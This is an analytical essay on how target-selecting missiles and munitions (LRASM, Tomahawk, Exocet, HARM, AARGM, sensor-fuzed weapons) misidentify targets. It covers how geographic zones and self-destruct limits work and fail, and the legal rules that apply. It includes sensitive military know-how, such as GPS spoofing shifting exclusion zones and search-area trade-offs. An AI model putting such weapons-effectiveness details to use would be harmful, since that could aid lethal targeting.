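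Armed forces have since adopted LRASM widely. In June, *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that a B-2 bomber had fired one in a ship-sinking exercise. In September, *Australia Achieves Initial Operational Capability With LRASM and JASSM-ER Missiles* (Satam, 2026) described Australian test firings, including one from a patrol aircraft that struck a target ship. The B-52 is now getting the missile too, which means every bomber type in the current American fleet will carry it, according to *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* (Newdick, 2026). In November, *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) reported that BAE had delivered all the radio-frequency sensors for the eighth production lot. None of this shows how LRASM would distinguish a destroyer from a ferry. A hit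 on a target ship in an exercise is weak evidence that it can, unless there were other ships for the missile to reject.

### When a missile finds a different ship

Decades earlier, the US Navy had tried to attack ships far beyond the horizon. Its Tomahawk anti-ship missile became operational on surface ships in 1982, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Crews launched it towards the target's expected position. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page, the missile began a winding search some distance before that point, checking for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to lock on.

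The Navy had trouble knowing where the target was. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing that draws mainly on a book by the historian Norman Friedman, explains that the missile could reach about 250 nautical miles, much further than any sensor on the launching ship. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders to track shipping and plan missile routes that avoided merchant vessels. By the time the missile was in service, these reports were usually less than an hour old, but a warship at 30 knots travels 30 nautical miles in an hour.

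Naval Gazing reports the results of a 1980s simulation without identifying the original study. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the other 61 presumably hit nothing. The success rate was 50 percent for a captain who would accept any enemy ship, but 12 percent for one who wanted to sink a particular ship, far below the Navy's goal of 90 percent. Delegating more of the choice to the missile therefore makes the success rate about four times as high for the same hits, about one in ten of which are still on neutral ships.

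Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* dates the missile's withdrawal to 1994, after which the Navy converted its stock to attack land targets. Naval Gazing links the withdrawal to the end of the Cold War and describes wide dissatisfaction with the missile's performance. As with Tacit Rainbow, there is no sign that the Navy objected to letting the missile choose its target and gave it up for that reason. In 2017 the Navy began planning a new anti-ship Tomahawk.

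Missiles hit an apparently unintended ship during the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine jets fired Exocet missiles towards a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The warships fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar and can draw a missile away. Two Exocets then struck the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that the British had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. According to Think Defence, a British defence website, the missiles flew through the chaff before they detected the ship, and 12 men died.

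A member of Parliament later asked how missiles aimed at Hermes had been deflected. According to Parliament's official record, Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983), the minister Peter Blaker replied that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and instead locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which lay at the outer limit of their search area. Blaker confirmed that the fleet had fired chaff but did not confirm that the missiles had been heading for Hermes or that chaff had diverted them. Some of the evidence remains secret, including a closed file of witness statements to the official inquiry listed in the National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* (1982).

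The Atlantic Conveyor was probably a lawful target even if the Argentine pilots had not meant to hit it. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) explains that a ship can become a lawful target if it carries troops or supplies warships. The Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military helicopters and ammunition, but the missiles' radar could not have detected any of that. A neutral merchant ship of similar size in the same place would probably have been in the same danger. Breaking the missiles' lock on one ship also did not end the attack, because they went on searching.

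Matching ships to a class should help with this problem. A missile looking for a particular class of frigate should reject a container ship, however large its radar echo, and keep searching or end its flight.

### The San Remo rule on missiles beyond the horizon

The Exocet and the anti-ship Tomahawk were both in service when lawyers and naval experts drew up the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of war at sea. The ICRC, which took part, describes it as non-binding guidance. States consult it partly because the 1977 treaty rules that protect civilians from attack apply only in part to fighting between ships.

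Rule 78 of the manual requires forces to follow its ordinary rules on distinguishing lawful targets when they use missiles, including those that reach over the horizon. The drafters disagreed sharply about whether this was enough. According to the commentary in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Methods and means of warfare at sea* (1995), some wanted special rules for these missiles, possibly including requirements for their targeting systems and for self-destruct mechanisms. Others thought the general principles and existing duties to take precautions were sufficient, and their view prevailed.

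The manual therefore allows a missile to search beyond the horizon, provided that those who launch it can meet the ordinary rules. An enemy warship is a lawful target because of what it is, so correctly matching a ship to an enemy class settles most of the legal question. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, argues more broadly that the law constrains war at sea less than war on land, and that much of it will be unfamiliar to lawyers whose experience comes from Iraq and Afghanistan. The RAF put a laser on Brimstone for those campaigns. An attack that commanders would not have allowed there might be acceptable against a fleet in open water.

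The argument is much weaker for merchant ships. Doswald-Beck lists conduct that makes them targets, including laying mines, minesweeping and gathering intelligence. If one of two identical freighters is supplying a warship, a template of the hull cannot show which. Opposing navies can also sail ships of the same class. In both cases somebody has to know before launch where the right ship is, and keep the search area small enough to exclude the others.

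The drafters of rule 78 did not require self-destruct devices or ban fire-and-forget missiles because they felt that missiles travel too fast for a commander to reconsider after launch. That reason holds for the Exocets of 1982, which needed about two minutes to reach the British ships, but not for every missile the rule now covers. An NSM flying 300 kilometres at 1,050 kilometres an hour takes about 17 minutes, long enough for a ferry to enter the search area and for somebody to notice. Kongsberg also lists a two-way data link, which allows communication with the missile in flight, among the JSM's main features.

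### Testing the claim of "close to zero"

In its 2014 briefing, Kongsberg claims a "close to zero probability" of inadvertently attacking a civilian ship. The claim is one line on a slide, with no number, test conditions or definition of a civilian ship. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the claim to the company when they repeat it. Kongsberg's current product page, *Naval Strike Missile (NSM)*, goes further, saying that the seeker's target recognition "ensures" that the missile finds the correct target.

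The briefing mentions several firings in California between 2006 and 2011 and six in Norway in 2012 and 2013. The Norwegian series tested target recognition and whether the missile obeyed no-attack zones. Kongsberg does not report how many other ships were present for the missile to reject. Even if all six firings had tested its ability to reject other ships and none had gone wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. It takes about 300 firings without an error to show that the rate is below one percent.

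No navy will fire 300 missiles for this purpose, so the evidence has to come largely from simulation and from flights that carry the seeker past real ships. For the new anti-ship Tomahawk, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, asked for 16 test flights and a simulation that runs the missile's actual software. Kongsberg may have done far more simulated tests than live ones, but neither the briefing nor the product page gives any results.

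The claim is plausible for easy cases, such as telling a tanker from a frigate in a clear infrared image. Coastguard cutters, former warships in civilian use, ships partly hidden behind others, and any ship in bad weather are harder to identify.

The probability also depends on how many ships the seeker inspects. Suppose it mistakes one civilian ship in a thousand for its target, and each mistake is independent of the others. The risk of locking on to a civilian ship is then 0.1 percent if the missile passes one on its way to the target, and about two percent if it passes 20 in a busy strait.

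## Limits on where the weapon may search and strike

Crews can limit where a weapon searches, which reduces the number of things its seeker inspects, though they can't improve the seeker itself before a mission. Harpy has its permitted area, and planners set similar boundaries for Brimstone and the Naval Strike Missile. Air forces fired the American HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile) for years with hardly any such limits, and it hit things its crews had not meant to hit. Engineers later added the limits as an upgrade.

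HARM entered service in 1983. AIN's *Raytheon HDAM takes HARM to new heights*, an aviation-press article about one of the upgrades, reports more than 20,000 missiles produced and more than 4,000 fired in combat. A pilot normally fires at a particular radar, but the standard missile has a very sensitive seeker and will go after radars over a wide area, so it may not reach the one the pilot intended.

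### What HARM hit by mistake

During the 1991 Gulf War, an F-4G Wild Weasel fired a HARM that wrecked the tail of an American B-52 bomber. According to The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel’s Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52’s Tail*, there probably was a real enemy radar, but the bomber was in an unlucky position, and as the missile descended, its seeker locked on to the radar that aimed the bomber's tail gun. Others say it locked on to the bomber's missile-warning radar. In both versions the error would be the seeker's, because it switched away from the proper target the crew had chosen. In a rival account, the crew mistook the bomber's radar for an enemy one, and the seeker attacked the target they had picked.

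In Iraq on 24 March 2003, the error was more probably human. The radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar, according to the US Central Command account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained that the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

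The seeker apparently worked as intended, since the missile hit the battery that had locked on to the jet. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, an expert named Coyle said the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the plane but may have thought it was Iraqi. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. A Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado the day before and killed both crew members, so even a pilot who recognised the radar had reason to fear it.

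On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM destroyed an empty house three miles from the centre of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, and about 40 miles from the border. A NATO pilot had fired it in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to the jet. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the missile strayed after the radar went off the air, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. Neither the pilot nor the seeker seems to have picked a wrong target.

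The Los Angeles Times article *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* quotes analysts who speculated, while NATO was still investigating, that the Yugoslav crew had provoked the shot near the border and then deliberately switched off its radar. But the missile could have reached Sofia without any such plan, because a HARM that loses its radar signal can fly on until it runs out of range. In June, a British minister, Baroness Symons, told Parliament that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria during the conflict and that NATO had admitted to five of them. Her answer (Hansard, 1999) does not specify the types of missile.

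A boundary on a map would have helped most with the Sofia missile, because Bulgaria's borders were fixed and NATO knew them. It would have protected the Patriot battery only if someone had entered the battery's current position, and it would have left the pilot unable to stop a radar that seemed about to guide a missile at the plane. A boundary fixed to the ground would protect a bomber poorly, because the bomber flies in and out of it.

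### Impact zones and zones of exclusion

A missile can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its own position. *International HARM precision navigation upgrade* (2003), an article in an IEEE aerospace magazine, says that HARM had attacked friendly targets, most notably in the Gulf War. The United States, Germany and Italy were developing an upgrade with a satellite-navigation receiver and an inertial unit, which tracks the missile's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The upgrade was meant to make the missile more effective while nearly eliminating the risk to friendly forces.

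NAVAIR's *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, a news release from the US Navy's aviation command, describes a **missile impact zone**, where the missile may destroy a radar, and a **zone of exclusion**, which the homing system may not search. AFCEA's *Smart Missile Ready for Action*, an article in a defence-electronics magazine, gives the example of a missile that attacks targets on one side of a road and avoids a hospital on the other.

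These boundaries differ most in how they treat places the planners have overlooked. An exclusion zone won't protect a clinic that nobody has marked on the map, because planners draw those zones around places they know about. A small impact zone protects any clinic outside it, including one the planners have never heard of. But to set a small impact zone, planners must know roughly where the enemy radar is, and anti-radiation missiles are most useful when that location is unknown.

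A ban on searching an area also differs from a ban on striking it. The Sofia missile would have come down in Bulgaria without breaking a rule against searching there for radars, since it was apparently no longer following any signal by then. Keeping it out would have required a rule about where it could land, and enough control over the last part of its flight to enforce it.

The Navy's newer missile, the AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM), has both satellite navigation and a second seeker. Before the flight, planners enter the zones and a file describing the target, according to *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM)*, a briefing by the missile's maker, ATK (Larratt, 2009). In flight, the radio seeker measures the direction of a radar's signal. Direction alone does not show whether the radar is inside a zone, so the missile estimates the radar's position from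 its signals and stored terrain heights, according to another ATK briefing, *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* (Miller, 2008). It rejects targets inside what ATK calls "impact avoidance zones".

This test is only as accurate as the position estimate. If the seeker's bearing is wrong by one degree, the estimate will be off to one side by about 520 metres at a range of 30 kilometres and about 90 metres at five. At the longer range, that error is too large to establish which side of the road a radar is on. The missile has to keep refining the estimate as it approaches, or the planners have to leave a wide margin around the hospital.

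If the radar stops transmitting, AARGM uses the radar's approximate stored position and searches there with its own short-wavelength radar. This counters the tactic of switching off, but it removes some of the protection that came from homing on a distinctive signal. The missile now searches for an object by its radar echo, as Brimstone does, and the object may be parked among other vehicles. Larratt says the second seeker also lets AARGM attack targets that never transmit. The map boundaries therefore matter more than they did on the original HARM.

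The most specific public figures for zone storage are for another upgrade, Raytheon's HDAM (HARM Destruction of Enemy Air Defense Attack Module). AFCEA reports that an HDAM can store up to four software packages, each covering a geographic region and containing up to 25 exclusion zones. Neither Larratt nor Miller gives a number for AARGM.

Air forces were slow to buy upgrades that added these limits. Larratt lists the joint upgrade as discontinued. AIN reports that HDAM succeeded in three test firings and that Raytheon expected a Pentagon contract soon, but AFCEA later reported that it was on the Air Force's list of unfunded requirements for 2008 and 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Test Moves Upgraded HARM Closer to Air Force Use* reports that the Air Force awarded Raytheon a contract for a similar upgrade, the AGM-88F, in 2012, 21 years after the B-52 incident.

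The hardware that came with the limits also made the missile more dangerous to the enemy. Bill Reaves, a Raytheon manager, told FlightGlobal that the AGM-88F's navigation was meant to counter defenders' tactics against HARM and to reduce civilian damage and friendly fire. With satellite navigation, the missile can keep flying towards a radar that has switched off, or attack a set of coordinates without homing on a signal. It is hard to say whether the Air Force would have adopted zones of exclusion as soon if the hardware had not also made the missile more effective.

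### Flight tests of the zones

For the joint upgrade, engineers tested whether the missile would identify one target as outside its impact zone and switch to a second one inside. NAVAIR reports that it did, passing close enough to the simulated radar to have destroyed it and landing inside the zone. The boundary worked, but it redirected the attack instead of ending it. In a real mission, redirecting the attack is safe only if the planners know what the second target is.

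Raytheon tested the AGM-88F with a different choice of targets. An F-16 fired the missile at an emitter outside a zone of exclusion while a similar emitter transmitted inside the zone. Raytheon (2014) says the missile hit the emitter outside the zone. Raytheon (2015) describes a repeat of the test, flown that August, in which the emitter inside the zone again did not draw the missile away. An Air Force squadron fired the missile on a range in Utah, but Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the result to Raytheon's press release.

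AARGM's maker reports a more realistic test from August 2008, in which an air-defence unit near civilian structures and vehicles switched off its radar during the attack. According to Larratt, the missile hit the unit directly and did not engage the civilian structures. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also counted the shot as a success in its review, *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, but noted there that representative targets for this type of weapon did not exist.

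These tests are good evidence that a missile can obey a zone when the zone is in the right place and the missile's position is measured correctly. No published account mentions a test that deliberately broke either condition. As with the Norwegian missile tests, there are too few firings to give a useful error rate.

AARGM's later record gives some reason for caution. DOT&E reported that two of eight missiles landed "significant distances away" from their targets in tests of a software upgrade, and the causes are classified. The office's review for fiscal 2017 mentions faults in the guidance and navigation computer, but does not say whether these caused the misses or whether either missile left its permitted zone. Miller's briefing lists the zones among the functions of that same navigation system, so a fault there could both send the missile off course and disable the boundary. The Navy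 adjusted the software and fielded it in July 2017 without further live firings to check the corrections.

### Why the size of the area matters

A simple model shows how much shrinking the search area can help. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any particular weapon. A one-shot weapon sweeps an area of *A* square kilometres that contains one real target at a random place. False targets are scattered at random, at a density of *d* per square kilometre. The weapon's seeker recognises the real target with probability *t* and mistakes each false target for it with probability *f*. The weapon attacks the first object it accepts as the target.

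Let *k* = *d* × *f* × *A*. This is the average number of false targets the weapon would accept if it could search the whole area without attacking. The chance that it gets through the whole area without accepting any is e^(−*k*), and it is higher for part of the area. The real target is equally likely to be anywhere along the sweep, so averaging over all its possible positions gives these results:

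- The weapon hits the real target with probability *t*(1 − e^(−*k*))/*k*.
- It attacks nothing with probability (1 − *t*)e^(−*k*), because it must reject every false target and also miss the real one.
- It attacks a false target with the probability that remains.

Suppose there is one false target for every two square kilometres (*d* = 0.5), the seeker mistakes one in 50 of them for the real target (*f* = 0.02), and it recognises the real one nine times in ten (*t* = 0.9).

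| Area searched | Hits the real target | Attacks nothing | Attacks a false target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 km² | 71% | 6% | 23% |
| 79 km² | 62% | 5% | 33% |

The seeker is the same in every row. Reducing the area from 50 square kilometres to 10 cuts wrong attacks from about 23 percent to about 5 percent, and it also produces more hits. A seeker that made a fifth as many mistakes would have the same effect, but it could take years to develop. Planners can redraw a boundary in minutes if they know where the target is.

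The model assumes that a real target is present. If there isn't one, the weapon keeps inspecting false targets until the end of the sweep. The chance of a wrong attack then rises to 39 percent for a search area of 50 square kilometres and almost 10 percent for one of 10 square kilometres. Bad intelligence about whether a target is present can therefore do nearly as much harm as a bad seeker.

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the same mathematics for "wide area search munitions", small weapons that would fly over a battlefield looking for vehicles. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, writes that earlier analyses had found the rate of false-target attacks per square kilometre to be the most critical factor in these weapons' success. That rate is *d* × *f*. For a search of 50 square kilometres, success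 begins to fall quickly once the rate exceeds 0.01, the value in the illustration.

Designers still hoped for large search areas. According to a briefing slide on the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Targets* page, four LOCAAS munitions could search up to 100 square nautical miles, or about 86 square kilometres each. With the invented numbers above, each munition would attack a wrong target about 35 percent of the time. The slide also claims that collateral damage would be minimised, but over an area that large, this would require either a much better seeker or a nearly empty landscape.

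Jacques also points out that the rate of false attacks depends on where the weapon searches. A search for a missile launcher in the desert produces far fewer than a search for a command van near a motorway junction. Two areas of ten square kilometres can therefore carry very different risks, so a limit on area alone can be misleading. Planners also need some estimate of how many objects in the area resemble the target. Traffic tends to gather on the same roads that military vehicles use.

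Requiring two munitions to classify an object as a target before either attacks it also reduces false attacks. In Jacques's simulations, this raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 percent where false attacks were common. Where they were rare, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 percent because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target.

The second munition's mistakes are also not fully independent of the first's. In an example from Jacques, a seeker mistakes an average of ten percent of false targets for real ones, but the rate is much higher for some types than for others. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that a second makes the same mistake is 14.5 percent.

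Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived the formulas used above and asked what a commander gives up by capping the risk of a wrong attack. In their first example, the munition flies over an average of 25 false targets. The setting that maximizes hits gives 53.5 percent hits and 31.8 percent wrong attacks. A stricter setting limits wrong attacks to 20 percent and still gives 48.3 percent hits, so the munition keeps most of its military value in this example.

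The trade-off was far worse in another example, in which the planners knew roughly where the target was but let the munition search outwards to ten times the typical error in that position. To keep wrong attacks down to 20 percent, the seeker had to be so strict that it hit the target only 5.7 percent of the time. Kish and colleagues found that turning the sensor off partway through the search worked much better. By their formula, a munition that stops searching at twice the typical error would hit the target about 55 percent of the time under the same 20 percent cap. The contrast is extreme because the original radius was absurdly large, but it shows why a tighter target profile is a poor substitute for a smaller search area.

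### How delay enlarges the area

The smallest useful search area depends on how long ago the target was located. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour can be up to 1.7 kilometres away after five minutes, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about nine square kilometres. After 15 minutes the circle covers 79 square kilometres, about nine times as much, because its area grows with the square of the delay.

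In the illustration, a weapon that searches the whole circle makes a wrong attack about 5 percent of the time after five minutes and 33 percent after 15. Another ten minutes of waiting for approval or flying to the target would cancel the benefit of a seeker several times better. The real increase may be smaller because roads and rivers usually restrict where a vehicle can go, but they also restrict civilian traffic to the same places.

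Commanders can keep the area small, which limits the risk to civilians but wastes more weapons, because a weapon may arrive too late to find anything. They may be tempted to widen the area instead, especially when the target is important. They then take the greatest risk of a wrong attack when they know least about where the target is.

HARM does not fit this model exactly, because its seeker can receive signals from many radars at once instead of inspecting the ground strip by strip. But a larger permitted area still includes more radars that the missile could mistake for its target. Delay also matters much less when the target is a stationary radar, at least until its crew moves it.

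### How a geographic limit fails

An enemy can jam the satellite signals that the weapon uses to stay within its boundary. The weapon must then rely on its inertial unit, whose errors grow with time. A HARM travelling at Mach 2 can cover 50 miles in about two minutes, which leaves little time for errors to build up. A loitering munition can be in the air for hours, so its errors can grow much larger.

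Spoofing is worse, because false satellite signals can give the missile a wrong position without any sign of failure. If the missile calculates that it is 500 metres west of its true position, every zone on its map moves 500 metres east on the ground. It could then reject a radar in open country and attack one beside the hospital, while its records showed no boundary violations.

Designers expected such attacks and gave the joint HARM upgrade a receiver with an anti-spoofing module. Northrop Grumman's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* (2023), a data sheet from AARGM's current maker, says that future missiles will use M-Code, a military satellite signal designed to resist jamming. It also says that controlling impact zones relies on satellite and inertial navigation aided by terrain data.

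It is hard to test how well these defences work. In 2003 DOT&E warned that test ranges could not adequately assess AARGM's ability to discriminate between targets. By 2025 the missile had a longer-range successor, AARGM-ER. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reported that most ranges could not test the new missile against advanced targets amid electronic interference. One of that year's three test shots succeeded, and range safety officers ended another after release. The Navy tested AARGM-ER again in January. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026) reports that the missile builds on AARGM's capabilities, which include impact zones and impact-avoidance zones.

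A boundary fails if its coordinates are wrong, even when the weapon navigates perfectly. An error of one-hundredth of a degree in latitude moves a zone by 1.1 kilometres. Coordinates can also go out of date before launch, for example if a Patriot battery moves overnight and the exclusion zone still covers its old position. Wider exclusion zones allow for such errors, but they also give an enemy more room to operate radars safely. AFCEA notes that radars and anti-aircraft weapons in Iraq and Serbia were often deliberately placed close to schools and hospitals.

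Finally, **civilians can enter the permitted area after programming**. The missile compares positions with a map, and the map doesn't change when a family drives into an impact zone. AFCEA says that crews can load targeting data into HDAM before or during their flight, although Raytheon's programme director recommended loading it beforehand to reduce the pilot's workload. Loading it earlier means the map is older when the missile is fired. In 2008 Miller proposed a two-way data link that would let a controller on the ground update AARGM's avoidance zones while the missile was flying. The link would help only if somebody saw the family and the update reached the missile in time.

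The length of the flight therefore affects how well a boundary protects people. Few people have time to wander into the impact zone of a HARM that arrives two minutes after launch, but they have hours to wander into that of a Harpy NG.

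## Time limits and what happens when no target is found

Lawyers and engineers have limited how long a weapon may stay dangerous, as well as where it may search. The oldest such time limit comes from the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, often called Hague VIII. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Article 1 forbids torpedoes that do not "become harmless when they have missed their mark".

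A 1907 torpedo ran in a straight line and could not search for a target. If it missed and stayed afloat, it became a drifting mine that a neutral merchant ship might strike days later. A torpedo that filled with water and sank at the end of its run complied with the rule.

Rule 79 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual differs slightly from the 1907 rule, requiring torpedoes to sink or otherwise become harmless when they have "completed their run". For a torpedo that runs straight, this changes almost nothing. But a homing torpedo can pass its target, turn round and search again. Read literally, the 1907 rule requires it to be harmless after that first pass, while the San Remo rule lets it go on attacking until its battery or fuel runs out.

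The newer wording also better suits weapons that choose their own targets. It is easy to tell when a torpedo's motor has stopped, but hard to say when the torpedo has missed its mark if nobody picked a particular ship. However, the rule does not limit how long the run may last.

Hague VIII binds states only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. A legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

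### Safety distances and depth limits

The 1907 rule protects ships that come along after a torpedo has missed. Homing torpedoes added a danger at the start of the run, because the nearest propeller usually belonged to the vessel that had just fired.

The Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its microphones switched on. At about 24 knots, this gave the submarine that fired it roughly half a minute to get out of the way. The torpedo could still turn back towards a noisy submarine, so crews had orders to dive deep or keep silent after firing.

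Depth limits worked in a similar way. The Mark 24 homing torpedo, which American aircraft dropped on submerged submarines, stopped steering by sound near the surface so that it would not home on friendly ships. A submarine attacking surface ships could protect itself by staying deeper than its torpedo would go.

These safeguards worked because the crew knew where its own side would be, so the torpedo did not have to tell friend from enemy. They did not protect a neutral freighter whose propellers were louder than the target's.

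### A search that lasts eight seconds

Engineers later built weapons that search for only a few seconds and then destroy themselves. The CBU-105, a guided version of the American sensor fuzed weapon, is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each with its own sensors. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes how it works:

1. Above the target area, an explosive charge cuts open the bomb's casing and a gas bag pushes out ten canisters.
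2. A parachute slows each canister and turns it upright. At a set height the canister drops its parachute, and four disc-shaped warheads called Skeets swing out from its sides.
3. A rocket motor spins the canister and lifts it. The canister then releases the Skeets, which fly off still spinning.
4. Each Skeet scans the ground beneath it with an infrared sensor and a laser.
5. If the readings match the target profile, the Skeet explodes in the air. The explosion turns a copper dish into a slug that can pierce the thin armour on top of a vehicle.
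6. If the Skeet finds no match, it destroys itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground.
7. If self-destruction fails, the battery runs down within minutes of landing, and the fuze no longer has the power to fire.

A Skeet can arm only if its canister spins at the right rate to release it and the Skeet then keeps spinning. A Skeet that hits the ground still attached to its canister should therefore be unarmed.

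Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each carry two submunitions. The BONUS submunition falls on small wings at 45 metres a second and turns 15 times a second, dropping three metres with each turn. It scans 32,000 square metres, a circle about 200 metres across, in less than four seconds. It rejects any object that its laser measures as too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat doesn't match the target profile. Jenzen-Jones cautions that older weapons of this kind have limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

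The planners' information can be old when the crew fires, but such a short search adds little to its age. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers only 80 metres in eight seconds.

Designers also have to expect many submunitions to find no target. In Iraq in 2003, American gunners fired 108 SADARM shells, which have a similar design and carry two submunitions each, and destroyed 48 vehicles. If destroying each vehicle took one submunition, the other 168 missed, did too little damage or never found a target. Self-destruction is therefore part of the weapon's ordinary operation, and even a small failure rate in the self-destruct mechanism matters.

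### The five conditions in the cluster munitions treaty

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a weapon from the ban if it meets five conditions, which are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Jenzen-Jones applies them as follows:

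| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 6–7 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |

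The CBU-105 has the required sensors and fail-safes, but it carries too many submunitions, and they are too light. Its maker, Textron, does not count the Skeets as submunitions. If only the canisters counted, the bomb would fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, because each canister weighs 29 kilograms. Jenzen-Jones counts the Skeets because the bomb disperses them and they work by exploding, which meets the treaty's definition of an explosive submunition.

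Dropping a single canister would still be illegal because, although it holds only four Skeets, each is 600 grams too light. If the Skeets weighed more than four kilograms, the same canister would be legal. Jenzen-Jones cites a critic who considers the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because neither can be shown to reduce area effects or the risk from unexploded submunitions. The treaty also sets no requirement for the accuracy of the bomb or shell that delivers the submunitions, and the two shells it permits are unguided, while the CBU-105 is guided.

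The case for the limit on number is stronger than this criticism suggests. A single mistaken release of a CBU-105 starts 40 searches. Delivering 40 submunitions with BONUS takes 20 shells, which gives a commander more chances to stop. It is harder to see what the weight limit adds once the number is capped.

The condition about a single target object also gives less protection than it seems to. A Skeet's sensors pick out one object, but its warhead fires 16 smaller slugs around the main one, and these can hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby.

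During the treaty negotiations, some states proposed a simpler test, which would have allowed any cluster munition with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below one percent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined the bomblet of that name, which had become the model for this proposal. The M85 is a mechanical bomblet with no target sensors. Its supporters claimed that less than one percent failed, but the study estimated that about ten percent failed when Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006. At the three sites with the best data, the rate was between 9.6 and 12.2 percent.

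The tests had been misleading partly because bomblets usually landed on hard ground, which set off the main fuze and left the self-destruct mechanism largely untested. In combat, some bomblets were damaged as they left the shell or collided with each other before arming, and the same damage disabled both the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism.

King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately check whether a weapon met a limit on its failure rate. The treaty's conditions are easier to check because an inspector can count submunitions, weigh them and look for a self-destruct circuit, but finding the circuit does not show how often it works in combat. The M85 results are only indirect evidence about sensor-fuzed weapons, which use electronic fail-safes and much larger submunitions.

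### Promised and observed reliability

The United States, which has not joined the treaty, limited the failure rate instead. Under a 2008 policy, it could export only cluster munitions that left no more than one percent unexploded "after arming", and the buyer had to agree not to use them where civilians were known to be present. In 2011 the Pentagon's export agency said that the CBU-105 was the only cluster munition with a submunition that met the one percent limit.

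Textron claimed on its website that the weapon was more than 99.6 percent reliable, citing combat use and over 600 operational tests, according to a 2016 column in Common Dreams. Defense Department figures, collected in a briefing by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, put the failure rate at 2.7 percent for early versions and 0.8 percent for the improved one. The briefing's table counts ten submunitions per bomb, so the 0.8 percent rate would mean an average of one failure in about 12 bombs. If that rate applies instead to each of the 40 Skeets, the average would be one failure in about three bombs.

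DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)* reported in 1998 that some bombs had also opened too high in tests, probably because of a faulty proximity fuze. A count of unexploded Skeets would miss this fault, because the Skeets from such a bomb might all work and still search the wrong ground. A later Pentagon review with the same title says that the improved version met all its requirements but gives no failure rate.

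The best public evidence from combat comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began using the weapon in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six attacks and found evidence in three of them of canisters with Skeets still attached. The group chairs the international campaign against cluster munitions, so it is not neutral, but it published photographs and its researchers visited some of the sites.

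After an attack near a cement factory in Amran in February 2016, workers photographed three failed canisters. One still had four Skeets attached and the others had two each, and a ninth Skeet lay unexploded on the ground. At a one percent failure rate, it would take about 900 Skeets, or more than 22 bombs, to produce nine failures, but researchers photographed the casing of just one bomb.

The figures from Sanhan, near the capital, are worse but come from witnesses' memories. A guard told Human Rights Watch that he saw at least 20 unexploded Skeets after an attack on a fort there in May 2015. A photographer later saw at least 11 canisters, so at least two bombs had fallen. At a one percent failure rate, 20 failures would be expected from 50 bombs.

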